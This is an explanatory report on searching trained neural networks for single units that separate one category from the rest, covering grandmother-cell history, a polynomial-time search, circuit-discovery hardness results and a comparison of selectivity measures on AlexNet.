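# Finding a unit inside a trained classifier that separates one category of inputs from the rest

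## What it means for a unit to separate a category

A neural network classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as a photograph, to one of a fixed list of categories. To do this, it computes thousands or millions of intermediate numbers. This report is about whether any one of those numbers, by itself, is high for every member of some category and low for everything else. Neuroscientists argued about the same question for brain cells long before anyone asked it about software, and much of the vocabulary (gnostic neuron, grandmother cell, concept cell) comes from them.

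### Units, activations and directions

A network of the simplest kind is a stack of layers, and each layer is a row of units. A unit computes one number per input, its activation. It multiplies each activation in the layer below by a weight, adds up the products, adds a constant, and (in most modern networks) replaces a negative total with zero:

*A*ᵥ(*x*) = max(0, *w*₁*a*₁(*x*) + … + *w*ₙ*a*ₙ(*x*) + *b*)

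Here *x* is the input, *v* is the unit, the *a*'s are the activations of the units below, the *w*'s are the weights and *b* is the constant. During training, an algorithm runs through labelled examples and adjusts the weights and constants until the top layer gives the right label most of the time. After that they stay fixed, so the same photograph always produces the same activations. Image networks often apply one set of weights at every position in the picture. Such a set, called a channel, produces a grid of numbers, which researchers usually reduce to its maximum or average to treat the channel as one unit.

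Take an invented classifier for cats, dogs and cars, with three units in a hidden layer (a layer between input and output). Its activations on six photographs might look like this:

| Photograph | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat on a sofa | 4.0 | 2.1 | 0.0 |
| Cat asleep | 3.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Cat in grass | 5.2 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| Dog | 1.2 | 2.6 | 0.9 |
| Car | 0.0 | 0.3 | 3.0 |
| Fox | 3.6 | 1.1 | 1.5 |

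Unit 1 reaches at least 3.1 on every cat and at most 1.2 on the dog and the car, so without the fox, a threshold such as 2 separates the cats perfectly. Units 2 and 3 have no such threshold even without the fox. With the fox included, no threshold works for unit 1 either, because it reaches 3.6 on the fox, which is higher than its value on the sleeping cat.

A weighted sum of units can still separate the cats from the rest. Unit 1 minus unit 3 gives the cats scores of 4.0, 2.9 and 4.1, while the fox scores 2.1 and the dog and car score lower still. A weighted sum like this is called a direction. A linear probe is a direction plus a threshold, fitted to labelled activations to predict a category. A learned feature is one output of a second model, such as a sparse autoencoder, trained to re-describe a layer in terms of many parts, only a few of them active at once. Researchers build probes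 and learned features on top of the network's own units.

A classifier with a "cat" label already has an output number for cats, so a unit that separates a category is interesting when it is in a hidden layer or when the network has no label for that category.

### The formal statement

Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, turned the question into a precise computational problem, which they call Bounded Gnostic Neurons. They work with multi-layer perceptrons, the plain stacks of layers described above. Whoever poses the problem supplies a network, two sets of inputs *X* and *Y*, a whole number *k* and a threshold *t*. The task is to return at least *k* units such that every unit *v* among them satisfies

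*A*ᵥ(*x*) ≥ *t* for every *x* in *X*, and *A*ᵥ(*y*) < *t* for every *y* in *Y*,

or else to report that the network has no such set of units.

*X* is a list of examples of the category. *Y* is the contrast set, the inputs on which the unit must stay below the threshold. *k* is the number of such units to look for, so with *k* = 1 the question is whether such a unit exists.

A unit fails the condition if it is inactive on even one cat or active on even one input that isn't a cat, such as a fox. A unit that is inactive on every cat and active on everything else also fails, although it would be just as informative.

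In the problem as Adolfi and colleagues state it, the threshold *t* is given in advance and is the same for every unit. This is awkward in practice because one unit's activations may range from 0 to 5 and its neighbour's from 0 to 500. A natural relaxation is to let each unit have its own threshold. A suitable threshold then exists exactly when the unit's lowest activation on *X* is higher than its highest activation on *Y*. Any value above the highest activation on *Y* and no higher than the lowest on *X* will work. A unit that passes this test is a separating unit. Adolfi and colleagues note that the check is fast for finite lists of inputs, but they leave open how hard the problem becomes when the condition has to hold over all possible inputs.

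Most of the difficulty in defining separation comes from choosing *Y*, the contrast set. A claim that a unit separates cats is incomplete unless *Y* is specified. Adding inputs to *Y* can reduce the number of separating units but never increase it. If *Y* is empty, every unit separates every category. If *Y* contains only cars, a unit that responds to fur or eyes will probably pass as a cat unit. Including foxes, lynxes and plush toys makes the test much harder. Someone must also decide where to put ambiguous inputs, such as a cartoon cat or a photograph of a cat and a dog together.

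If some member of *X* and some member of *Y* produce identical activations throughout a layer, no unit or direction in that layer can separate the two sets.

### From gnostic neurons to Jennifer Aniston

In 1967, the Polish neurophysiologist Jerzy Konorski proposed gnostic neurons, single cells that each represent a whole perception, such as a face or a familiar object. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel had already found cells in the visual cortex that respond to lines at a particular orientation, and had proposed that these feed cells that respond to more complex features. Konorski reasoned that if this hierarchy continued upward, gnostic neurons should be at the top.

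The term "grandmother cell" comes from a joke Jerome Lettvin told his students at MIT in 1969, about a fictional neurosurgeon who removed the several thousand cells that encoded a patient's overbearing mother and then moved on to grandmother cells. The term never acquired a fixed meaning. Barwich (2019), in *The Value of Failure in Science*, argues that people conflated grandmother cells with gnostic units, a different idea, and never settled whether a grandmother cell should respond to one's own grandmother or to grandmothers in general. In the notation above, nobody had said what belonged in *X* and what in *Y*. The popular version also has exactly one cell per concept, which invites the objection that losing the cell would mean losing the concept. Konorski and Lettvin, however, both assumed many cells per concept.

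The best-known evidence comes from Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005). In *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, they recorded from eight people with epilepsy in whom surgeons had implanted electrodes to locate the source of their seizures. In a first session, the researchers showed each patient about 94 pictures of celebrities, landmarks, animals and objects. In a later session, they showed three to eight different views of each celebrity, landmark, animal or object whose picture had made at least one cell respond.

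One patient saw 87 pictures in the second round. A cell in the left hippocampus, a region involved in memory, fired in response to all seven photographs of the actress Jennifer Aniston on her own, with an average of 4.85 spikes in a window of 300 milliseconds. The cell was almost silent before a picture appeared and gave little or no response to the other 80 pictures. The researchers varied a threshold on the cell's response and compared hits with false alarms at each setting. The summary score was 1.00, its maximum, which means that some threshold separated the seven photographs from the other 80 pictures without error, so the cell was a separating unit for this set of pictures.

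But the contrast set included photographs of Aniston with the actor Brad Pitt, and the cell did not respond to them. If the category had been "pictures with Jennifer Aniston in them", the same recording would have counted as a failure. In *Invariance of Single Cells in Human MTL*, the supplement to the 2005 work, Quian Quiroga describes a recording from the same session that showed a response to the couple but no significant response to Aniston alone. A recording from another patient showed responses to both the Sydney Opera House and the Baha'i Temple. The researchers counted the two buildings as one landmark because the patient thought both were the Opera House. That seems fair, but it is a decision about how to define *X*, and the recording's near-perfect score depends on it.

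In Scientific American's *A Single Brain Cell Stores a Single Concept* (2013), three of the researchers recount that they repeated the experiment the next day with many more pictures related to Aniston, and that the neuron also fired to Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in the television series *Friends*. This may not have been the same neuron, since the supplement lists the unit that responded to a *Friends* co-star as different from the one in the main figure. Either way, a unit can seem specific to one person when tested on 80 pictures and stop separating her from the rest when one more picture is added, even though the unit itself hasn't changed.

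One can still call the cell a detector by redrawing its category as the two blonde women from *Friends*. The researchers concede that the dispute then becomes semantic. But the problem is more serious, because any unit separates the inputs on which its activation is high from the rest. The claim that a unit separates a category is therefore meaningful only if someone chooses the category first.

A cell can respond to many different things and still look perfectly selective in a test of about 80 pictures. *Sparse Representation in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe* (Waydo, Kraskov and colleagues, 2006) used recordings from 1,425 units to estimate the fraction of stimuli to which a typical cell in this part of the brain responds. The average estimate was about 0.54%. If an adult recognises between 10,000 and 30,000 distinct things, each cell responds to somewhere between 50 and 150 of them. But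 sessions averaged 88 pictures, and 0.54% of 88 is about half a picture, so a cell with a hundred triggers would typically respond to one picture in a session, or none. The paper treats its figure as an upper bound, partly because the patients saw so many familiar faces, so the true number of triggers may be well below a hundred. Quian Quiroga and colleagues had already argued informally that finding an effective picture in so short a time suggested that each cell has more than one.

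Similar claims about artificial networks followed. In 2012 Quoc Le and colleagues reported a unit that responded to cat faces in a network trained on frames from YouTube videos. In 2017 Alec Radford and colleagues reported a "sentiment neuron" in a network trained only to predict the next character of Amazon reviews. Its activation tracked whether a review was favourable. Neither network had been given labels for the category in question, which was part of the fascination. Both units had a strong tendency to separate their category from other inputs, but neither met the all-or-nothing condition above.

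### Separating, representing, being used

Someone who reports a "cat neuron" may mean that the unit separates cats from other inputs, that it represents the concept of a cat, or that the network uses it to reach its answer. People often confuse these claims, but evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for the others.

Separation is a claim about numbers. Given the network, *X* and *Y*, anyone can check it.

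To say that a unit represents a category is a stronger claim than to say that it separates the category, and people disagree about how much stronger. At a minimum, the unit's activation should follow the concept rather than something that happens to appear with it in the test pictures. If every cat in *X* is on a sofa and no input in *Y* contains a sofa, a unit that detects sofas separates the cats perfectly. Waydo and colleagues raise a similar concern about the cells they studied, which might signal how recent or familiar a picture is rather than who is in it.

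The evidence that a unit separates a category is stronger if the unit responds to the same thing in very different forms. One cell in the 2005 recordings fired to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, to a drawing of her, to her in costume as Catwoman (but not to other people dressed as Catwoman) and to her written name. These share no simple visual feature. Such cells are a minority. Eight of the 132 responsive units in 2005 responded to a person or object and also to its name. *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep* reports a later set of recordings in which 314 units responded to exactly one picture, and 86 of them also responded to the matching written name.

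The same result can count against a unit separating a category and in favor of the unit representing it. Bausch, Niediek and colleagues (2021), in *Concept neurons in the human medial temporal lobe flexibly represent abstract relations*, studied 61 concept neurons while patients compared pictures. Thirty-three of the neurons also responded to pictures of other things, but only when the task required a comparison with the neuron's preferred concept. Those 33 fail a strict test of separation over pictures, but their extra responses arguably strengthen the evidence that they represent the concept, because the patients had reason to be thinking of it at that moment. A concept can also be present in a layer without any single unit separating it. If one cell fires to faces A and B and another to faces B and C, only the two together identify B.

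A classifier uses a unit if changing the unit's activation would change the output. The definition of a gnostic neuron does not require this. Adolfi and colleagues treat removing units, fixing their activations and swapping activations between inputs as separate problems, and mention an effect on behaviour as an optional extra condition. A unit could separate cats perfectly from other inputs and still have no effect on the output, if all its weights to the next layer were zero.

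The Aniston cell may be a milder case. Its discoverers believe that the cell serves memory and that the patient did not need it to recognise the actress. They point to H.M., a patient who lost the hippocampus on both sides of his brain to surgery in 1953. He could still recognise people he had known before, but could not form new lasting memories. A network can also need a unit that does not separate the category. In the invented classifier, unit 3 does not separate the cats at any threshold, but a network that computed its cat score as unit 1 minus unit 3 would need unit 3 to keep the fox's score below the cats' scores.

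## How to search a network for a separating unit

For each unit, the search needs only its lowest activation on the category *X* and its highest activation on the contrast set *Y*. One pass through the inputs is enough to collect both.

### The algorithm

1. For every unit *v*, open two records: low(*v*), which starts at plus infinity, and high(*v*), which starts at minus infinity.
2. Run the network on one input and read every unit's activation.
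3. If the input belongs to *X*, replace low(*v*) wherever the new activation is lower. If it belongs to *Y*, replace high(*v*) wherever the new activation is higher.
4. Repeat until no inputs are left.
5. Report every unit for which low(*v*) > high(*v*), together with a threshold above high(*v*) and no higher than low(*v*). The midpoint is a sensible choice, because it leaves equal room on both sides.

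Here is the search on an invented network, with bicycles as the category:

| Photograph | Set | Unit A | Unit B | Unit C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle against a wall | *X* | 6.1 | 40 | 0.0 |
| Racing bicycle | *X* | 3.8 | 55 | 0.0 |
| Child's bicycle | *X* | 4.4 | 38 | 0.0 |
| Motorcycle | *Y* | 2.9 | 47 | 0.7 |
| Pram | *Y* | 1.0 | 12 | 1.9 |
| Tree | *Y* | 0.0 | 3 | 2.2 |
| **Lowest on *X*** | | 3.8 | 38 | 0.0 |
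| **Highest on *Y*** | | 2.9 | 47 | 2.2 |
| **Result** | | separates | fails | fails |

Unit A passes, with a midpoint threshold of 3.35. Unit B fails only because of the motorcycle photograph. Without it, the highest activation on *Y* would be 12, and any threshold above 12 and up to 38 would work. Unit C also fails, although it clearly carries information about bicycles.

Two photographs are enough to prove that a unit fails. Unit B's activation is 38 on the child's bicycle and 47 on the motorcycle, and checking more photographs can't change the result, because low(*v*) can only decrease during the search and high(*v*) can only increase. Proving that a unit passes requires checking every input in both lists.

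### Choices that change the answer

Adolfi and colleagues' version of the problem uses one threshold for all units. Suppose someone drops the motorcycle from the table and asks for two bicycle units. Unit A now needs a threshold above 1.0 and up to 3.8, and unit B needs one above 12 and up to 38. Both units separate the bicycles, but no single threshold works for both, so a search with a common threshold finds no such pair in the network.

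Differences of this size are common. Wilam (2026), in *Calibrated concept profiles*, points out that one neuron's usual activation may be near 0 and another's near 3, and that one may vary by tenths and another by tens. Wilam subtracts each neuron's mean on ordinary inputs and divides by its spread, which makes a common threshold more reasonable. The adjustment makes no difference if each unit has its own threshold, because shifting and rescaling all of a unit's activations leaves their order unchanged.

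A threshold set separately for each unit can still fit the category poorly. *Network Dissection* (2017), a method for labelling the channels of image networks, sets each channel's threshold at the level its activation exceeds at 0.5% of image locations, regardless of the category. If bicycles fill 2% of locations, a channel that exceeds its threshold at 0.5% of all locations can cover at most a quarter of the bicycle area, however well it tracks bicycles.

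**Units that are low on the category.** Unit C's activation is zero on every bicycle and at least 0.7 on everything else, so a threshold of 0.5 separates the two sets. The definition of a separating unit excludes Unit C because its activation is lower on bicycles, but the next layer could still use it by giving it a negative weight. The same search finds such units if the signs of the activations are reversed.

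*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) lists neurons with their AUROC, the chance that a random member of the category scores higher than a random non-member. Some neurons have an AUROC of 1.000 and others 0.000. These AUROCs are based on signed percentages rather than raw activations, but a search for high values alone would still miss the neurons at 0.000, which separate the two groups as well as those at 1.000.

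A ReLU replaces negative totals with zero, so inputs with different negative totals become tied. Because no activation can then be below zero, a unit fails the ordinary test if its activation on even one bicycle is zero. Ties can also make a unit fail the reversed test. If unit C's activation on an added photograph of a cloud were zero, the cloud would tie with the bicycles and unit C would fail.

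One way to avoid this is to read the total before the ReLU, where the bicycle might be at −0.2 and the cloud at −6. *Psychological Concept Neurons* (2026), a search for concept-selective neurons in language models, also reads units before their nonlinearity. This removes the ties, but in a ReLU network a unit may then pass because of a difference that never reaches the next layer, which receives zero in both cases.

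A channel in an image network produces a grid of activations, which has to be reduced to one number to rank images. The usual reductions, the maximum and the average, can produce different rankings. On a 6-by-6 grid, for example, a small bicycle in the distance might produce 8 at one position and 0 at the other 35, while a brick wall produces 1 everywhere. The bicycle image then ranks higher by maximum, 8 to 1, but lower by average, 0.22 to 1.

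*Expert identification of visual primitives used by CNNs during mammogram classification* (2018) used the maximum, which suits a category that may occupy a small part of the picture. *Network Dissection* enlarges the grid to the size of the image and compares it, location by location, with an outline of the object, so it doesn't need to reduce the grid to a single number. This test is stricter in one respect, because a channel that responds to the road under every bicycle could pass a test on whole pictures but would match the outlines poorly.

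**From many tokens to one number.** A language model computes a separate activation for every token, which is a word or piece of a word. *Finding Experts in Transformer Models* (Suau, Zappella and Apostoloff, 2020) takes each unit's maximum activation over the sentence, so that sentences of any length produce one number. A longer sentence has more chances to produce a high maximum, so a difference in length between *X* and *Y* can affect the result. Averaging over the tokens instead dilutes a signal that is strong at only one or two of them. Another common choice is the activation at the last token, which can draw on the whole text in models that process text from left to right.

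None of these is best in every case. In *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026), the last token worked best for detecting environmental content, and the maximum worked best for social and governance content. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) compared the two in six cases, and the maximum did worse in all six, by up to 0.10 AUROC. But that comparison used directions fitted at the last token, so the loss shows that they transfer badly to other tokens. It is little evidence about a single unit, because using one involves no such fitting.

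If the category has a definite place in the text, it is better to read the unit's activation there. For a "for" loop in Python, Wilam reads every neuron at the first token of the loop, and uses a comparison set in which the same word appears in a string, a comment or some other role. Even then, a neuron's usual activation on the same word can differ between the first line of a program and the twentieth.

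Whoever runs the search should decide beforehand whether to use a unit's maximum activation across tokens, its average, or its activation on the last token. Trying all three and keeping whichever produces a separating unit gives every unit three chances to pass.

### What the search costs

A million units and ten thousand inputs produce ten billion activations. Each activation needs one comparison, because each input is in either *X* or *Y*. At a billion comparisons a second, the comparisons take ten seconds. At four bytes per number, the two records per unit take about 8 megabytes, whereas a complete table of activations would take 40 gigabytes.

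Running the network takes more computation than the comparisons do. If the million units form 100 fully connected layers of 10,000, the network has about ten billion weights, and ten thousand inputs require about a hundred trillion multiplications. A graphics processor that sustains ten trillion multiplications a second needs another ten seconds. Moving the data will add time, but the job is still small.

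Published searches have been on a comparable scale. Suau and colleagues scored 414,720 units of the language model GPT-2 Large on 1,641 concepts, or about 680 million unit-concept pairs. In *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) applied the all-or-nothing test, which they call localist selectivity, to AlexNet, an image classifier with 1,000 labels. They examined 5,210 units on 721,536 photographs, or about 3.8 billion activations, and left out some units for lack of time. They also left out every photograph that AlexNet misclassified, which probably removed some of the hardest cases from both *X* and *Y*.

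If *Y* contains the photographs from all the other labels, a unit can separate only the label of the photograph that activates it most. That label is the only one to check for each unit, so even with a thousand labels, a separate search for each label is unnecessary.

### The theorem

Adolfi and colleagues prove that the problem can be solved in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps is at most some fixed power of the combined size of the network and both lists of inputs.

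The search takes polynomial time because each of its stages does. Running the network once takes polynomial time, so computing every unit's activation on every input does too. Comparing the activations with the threshold *t* takes one step per activation, and counting the units that pass, to check whether there are at least *k*, takes one step per unit. The search still takes polynomial time if each unit has its own threshold, because it then tracks a minimum and a maximum for each unit instead of comparing activations with *t*.

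The proof relies on *X* and *Y* being finite lists; the version that covers all possible inputs is a different problem.

Adolfi and colleagues add that the problem can still be solved in polynomial time if each unit must also affect the network's behaviour. To test one unit, someone silences it, runs the network again and checks whether the output changes. This can take a lot of computation, since testing a million units on ten thousand inputs takes ten billion runs, compared with ten thousand for the basic search. It makes sense to look for separation first and test only the units that pass. Testing twenty such units would take 200,000 runs.

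The order affects only the amount of computation if both conditions are pass-or-fail, but it can affect the result if each stage keeps only the highest-ranking units. In *Induction Meets Biology*, Pomerants, Nikankin and colleagues (2026) first estimated how much each neuron in a protein model affected its predictions, then kept 3,394 neurons (1.7% of the total) and studied what those respond to. The first step would have excluded a neuron that separated a category perfectly but had little effect on the predictions.

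*Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* (2026) shows how the two rankings can differ. In three of the five language models it covers, one neuron classified the inputs about as well as the whole attention head it belonged to (a head is a component that moves information between tokens). But the neuron whose removal (ablation) had the largest effect was not the one that carried the most information about the category. The paper's explanation is that several neurons carry overlapping versions of the same signal.

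### Why a set of units is harder to find than a single unit

Adolfi and colleagues also studied searches for circuits, sets of units that jointly produce some behaviour. Most of these turn out to be much harder:

| Problem | What the search must return | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Gnostic neurons | At least *k* units, each of which separates *X* from *Y* at threshold *t* | Polynomial |
| Sufficient circuit | At most *u* units that give the network's output on an input with all other units removed | NP-complete |
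| Ablation | At most *u* units whose removal changes the output on an input | NP-complete |
| Patching | At most *k* units whose activations, copied from a run on input *y*, produce *y*'s output on every input in a list | NP-complete |

For an NP-complete problem, anyone can check a proposed answer quickly, but nobody knows a method that finds an answer quickly in every case. A fast method for one such problem would give a fast method for all of them. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) note in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* that researchers strongly believe no such method exists. Adolfi and colleagues show that the problem remains hard even if the network is shallow or an approximately smallest set is enough.

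The gnostic-neuron problem is easy because each unit qualifies or fails by itself. Unit A separates the bicycles whether or not unit B is in the answer, so a million units require a million independent checks. In a circuit, the value of a unit depends on which other units are present. The number of possible sets doesn't fully explain why finding a circuit is harder, since the gnostic-neuron problem also returns a set.

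The proof for sufficient circuits shows this dependence clearly. It starts from an NP-complete puzzle in which one is given a group of people and a target number, which can grow with the group, and must find that many people who all know one another. For a target of ten, one can build a network with a unit for each person and a unit for each pair of acquaintances. A pair's unit is active only if the units for both people are present, and the output turns on only if at least 45 pairs are active, which is the number of pairs among ten people. A circuit limited to 57 units has room for the input, the output, ten people and 45 pairs, so it works only if those ten people all know one another. Whether a person belongs in the circuit depends on the other nine, so it can't be determined by scoring each person separately. The same construction works for any target number, so a fast way to find small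 circuits would also be a fast way to solve the puzzle.

Removing units one at a time can fail even in a tiny network. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) describe such a network with two binary inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂, and six components. The output is the XOR of the components, which is 1 when an odd number of them are 1. One component computes *x*₂, two compute *x*₁, two compute *x*₁ XOR *x*₂, and one is always 0, so the output always equals *x*₂.

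Suppose a search has reduced the circuit to *x*₂ and the two copies of *x*₁, which cancel, so the output is still correct. Removing any one of the three components makes the output wrong for some input, so the search stops. But removing both copies of *x*₁ would have left a correct circuit with a single component, *x*₂.

A more modest goal again reduces the computation needed. Adolfi and colleagues give a fast method for finding a sufficient circuit and one unit whose removal breaks it, though the circuit's other units may not be needed. The method uses binary search, so it takes about 20 evaluations for a network of a million units.

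These hardness results concern the worst case, and the acquaintance network is an artificial construction. Trained networks might have structure that makes small circuits easier to find. Adolfi and colleagues consider this possible but think the evidence so far is against it, because practical methods often return circuits that are larger than necessary or that fail to match the network on new inputs.

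### Allowing some mistakes

A unit rarely needs to be perfect, so the search can allow it to miss up to *a* members of the category and reach the threshold on up to *b* contrast inputs. The search then compares the (*a* + 1)th lowest activation on *X* with the (*b* + 1)th highest on *Y*, and the unit passes if the activation from *X* is higher. This is the original test when *a* and *b* are both zero. Any threshold above the value from *Y* and no higher than the value from *X* will work.

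Unit B passes if we allow one false alarm, because its second-highest activation on *Y* is 12, well below its lowest on *X*, which is 38. Allowing one miss instead doesn't help, because its second-lowest activation on *X* is 40, still below the motorcycle's 47. We would have to allow it to miss two of the three bicycles.

A more realistic test might use 1,000 members of the category and 9,000 contrast inputs, and require a recall of at least 95% and a false-positive rate of at most 1%. That permits 50 misses and 90 false alarms, so the search compares the 51st lowest activation on *X* with the 91st highest on *Y*. It must store 142 numbers per unit instead of two, or about 570 megabytes for a million units. The search still takes polynomial time, and every unit that passed the strict test passes this one. Graded measures score each unit instead of passing or failing it.

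Relaxing the test also gives a reason to combine units. One unit might catch racing bicycles and another children's bicycles, with neither reaching its threshold on any contrast input. All such units are easy to find because each can be checked independently. Finding the smallest group that together catches every bicycle is the set cover problem, which is NP-hard (at least as hard as the NP-complete problems above). Repeatedly adding the unit that catches the most remaining bicycles is quick and often gives a reasonably small group, but not always the smallest.

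## Measuring how well a unit separates a category

A unit that misses one heron in a thousand gets the same failing result on a pass-or-fail test as a unit that responds at random, so researchers also use graded scores. The choice of score matters because a unit that misses most of the category can still come close to the maximum on two of the popular ones.

### Seven measures on one set of numbers

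Suppose the category is herons, and three invented units produce these activations on 20 photographs:

| | Five herons (*X*) | Fifteen other photographs (*Y*) |
|---|---|---|
| Unit D | 9, 8, 6, 4, 1 | 7, 3, 2, 2, 1, and 0 on the other ten |
| Unit E | 15, 14, 13, 12, 11 | 10 on all fifteen |
| Unit F | 9, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.1 on three, 0 on the other twelve |

The strict test from the earlier sections is complete separation, which Gale and colleagues call localist selectivity. Unit E passes because its lowest heron is at 11 and everything else is at 10, but units D and F fail.

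Precision among the strongest inputs depends only on the top of the ranking:

precision at *k* = (members of *X* among the *k* strongest inputs) / *k*

With *k* = 4, unit D scores 0.75 because three of its four strongest photographs are herons. Herons further down the ranking don't affect the score. *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2014) used *k* = 60. With that value, a unit can score 1.00 on a category of a thousand members and still miss 940 of them.

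Class-conditional mean activity selectivity (CCMAS), which Morcos and colleagues introduced in 2018, compares averages:

CCMAS = (*μ*ₓ − *μ*ᵧ) / (*μ*ₓ + *μ*ᵧ)

Here *μ*ₓ is the unit's mean activation on the category and *μ*ᵧ its mean on everything else. For unit D these are 5.6 and 1.0, so the score is 4.6 / 6.6, or 0.70.

Recall at perfect precision is the share of the category that lies above every contrast input:

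recall at perfect precision = (members of *X* with an activation above the highest on *Y*) / (all members of *X*)

Unit D's activation is above 7 on two of the five heron photographs, so it scores 0.40. A single unusual photograph can sharply lower this score. If someone added a picture of a crane to *Y* and unit D's activation on it were 10, the score would drop to zero.

Informedness weighs both kinds of error at a given threshold:

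informedness = recall + specificity − 1

Specificity is the share of *Y* below the threshold, so informedness also equals recall minus the false-positive rate. Researchers usually report its maximum over all thresholds. Unit D's informedness is highest at a threshold of 4. Its activation reaches that threshold on four of the five herons and one of the fifteen other photographs, so its informedness is 0.80 + 0.93 − 1 = 0.73.

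AUROC is the chance that a random member of *X* scores higher than a random member of *Y*, and it doesn't require choosing a threshold. It equals the area under the ROC curve, which plots recall against the false-positive rate as the threshold falls from the highest activation to the lowest. Counting ties as half, the member of *X* scores higher on unit D in 68.5 of the 75 possible pairs, so the unit's AUROC is 0.91.

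The overlap score of *Network Dissection*, called intersection over union (IoU), applies to locations within images rather than to whole images:

IoU = (locations that are active and inside the object) / (locations that are active, inside the object, or both)

To compute the score here, we treat the 20 numbers as activations at 20 locations, five of them on a heron, and count the four strongest as active. For unit D, three locations are both active and on the heron, and six are active, on the heron, or both, so the score is 3/6, or 0.50.

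| Measure | Unit D | Unit E | Unit F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete separation | no | yes | no |
| Precision among the top four | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| CCMAS | 0.70 | 0.13 | 0.98 |
| Recall at perfect precision | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| Maximum informedness | 0.73 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| AUROC | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.52 |
| IoU of the top four | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.13 |

CCMAS ranks the three units in exactly the wrong order. Unit E separates the herons perfectly but activates highly on everything, so the two means are close. Unit F detects one heron in five, but its mean on the other photographs is almost zero, which pushes the ratio towards 1. Gale, Blything and colleagues (2019) constructed similar cases in *Selectivity metrics provide misleading estimates of the selectivity of single units*, and point out that CCMAS can exceed its supposed maximum of 1 when activations can be negative.

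Recall at perfect precision, maximum informedness and AUROC each equal 1 exactly when the unit separates the category completely, but they differ in how they measure partial separation. Unit E's IoU is below 1 only because four locations count as active and the heron fills five.

### AlexNet and the monarch butterflies

Gale and colleagues applied most of these measures to the 5,210 AlexNet units from their search, using the same 721,536 correctly classified ImageNet photographs. The units came from the last convolutional layer (conv5) and the two fully connected layers above it (fc6 and fc7). AlexNet dates from 2012, so the results are historical, but the comparison of the measures is still very thorough.

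None of the units completely separated any of the thousand classes, whereas earlier work on small recurrent networks had found units that did so for single letters or words. The other measures gave very different results. Of the 2,239 units tested in fc7, 1,487 had a CCMAS above 0.9, but only 14 had a precision above 0.9 among their 60 strongest photographs. The best recall at perfect precision in the three layers was 0.08, for a unit in fc7 that favoured monarch butterflies and had a precision of 0.97 and a CCMAS of 0.9. At least one photograph of something else activated this unit more strongly than 92% of the monarchs did.

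The 2019 paper also reports each unit's CCMAS for its second-best class, which makes the high scores easier to interpret. In fc7, the average CCMAS was 0.848 for the best class and 0.831 for the second-best. One unit scored 0.813 for maypoles and 0.808 for chainsaws. "Maypole unit" would be an odd label for it, because the most common class among the hundred photographs that activated it most strongly was orangutans, at 14%.

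Gale and colleagues examine unit 1199 in fc6 most closely. Of the 60 photographs that activate it most strongly, 59 show monarch butterflies, so its precision is 0.98, and its CCMAS is 0.92. Zhou and colleagues required a precision above 0.75, so by their standard the unit is a monarch detector. But a threshold just below the sixtieth-strongest activation catches only 59 of the 1,241 monarchs in the data, a recall of about 5%. The unit's activation is zero on 72 of the monarchs, or 5.8%.

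The unit's CCMAS is high mainly because its activation is zero on 596,734 photographs, which lowers its mean activation for everything other than monarchs. But it is still active on more than 120,000 photographs, nearly all of which show something other than a monarch.

Lowering the threshold catches more monarchs but also produces many false alarms. The unit's maximum informedness is 0.82, a respectable score, but Gale and colleagues report that more than 99% of the photographs above the threshold that gives this score are not monarchs. They report the same figure for the unit with the highest informedness, 0.91, which also favours monarchs, and the figure is at least 96% for every unit.

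In the accepted manuscript, Gale and colleagues define the false alarm rate as the share of non-members above the threshold, which is the false-positive rate. The 99% they report can't be a false-positive rate, because that would limit informedness to 0.01 and the unit scores 0.91. Their explanation of the result shows that it is the share of photographs above the threshold that are not monarchs, which is one minus precision.

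Even on that reading, "over 99%" is slightly too high. An informedness of 0.91 allows a false-positive rate of at most 9%, or about 65,000 of the 720,295 photographs without the monarch label. The rate reaches 9% only if the unit also detects all 1,241 monarchs, in which case non-monarchs make up about 98% of the photographs above the threshold. Unit 1199 has zero activation on some monarchs, so its recall can't exceed 94%, and the same calculation puts its share of non-monarchs at no more than about 98.7%. The error is small, and it is still true that almost all the photographs above these thresholds are not monarchs.

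### Why a rare category produces so many false alarms

A unit can have an informedness of 0.91 and still be wrong about most of the photographs above its threshold, because monarchs make up only 0.17% of the data, or about one photograph in 580. If *r* is the recall, *f* the false-positive rate and *p* the share of inputs that belong to the category, then

precision = *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

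Suppose a unit catches 95% of monarchs and 4% of everything else, which gives an informedness of 0.91:

| Test set | Monarchs | Others | Monarchs caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All the photographs | 1,241 | 720,295 | 1,179 | 28,812 | 4% |
| Equal numbers | 1,241 | 1,241 | 1,179 | 50 | 96% |

Both rows use the same unit and threshold. Informedness and AUROC would also be the same, apart from sampling noise, because neither depends on how common the category is, but precision depends on it heavily. To have a precision above 50% on the full set of photographs at this recall, the unit would need a false-positive rate below about 0.16%.

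In this example, a photograph above the threshold is about 23 times as likely to be a monarch as one picked at random, so the unit is informative even though 96% of the photographs above the threshold are false alarms. However, reporting an informedness of 0.91 without that false-alarm figure could mislead readers into assuming that the unit's activation identifies a monarch. The threshold that maximises informedness gives a change of one percentage point in recall the same weight as a change of one percentage point in the false-positive rate, but here the first is about 12 photographs and the second about 7,200. A stricter threshold makes sense if false alarms are a serious problem, but for unit 1199, a threshold that keeps only the top 60 photographs reduces recall to 5%.

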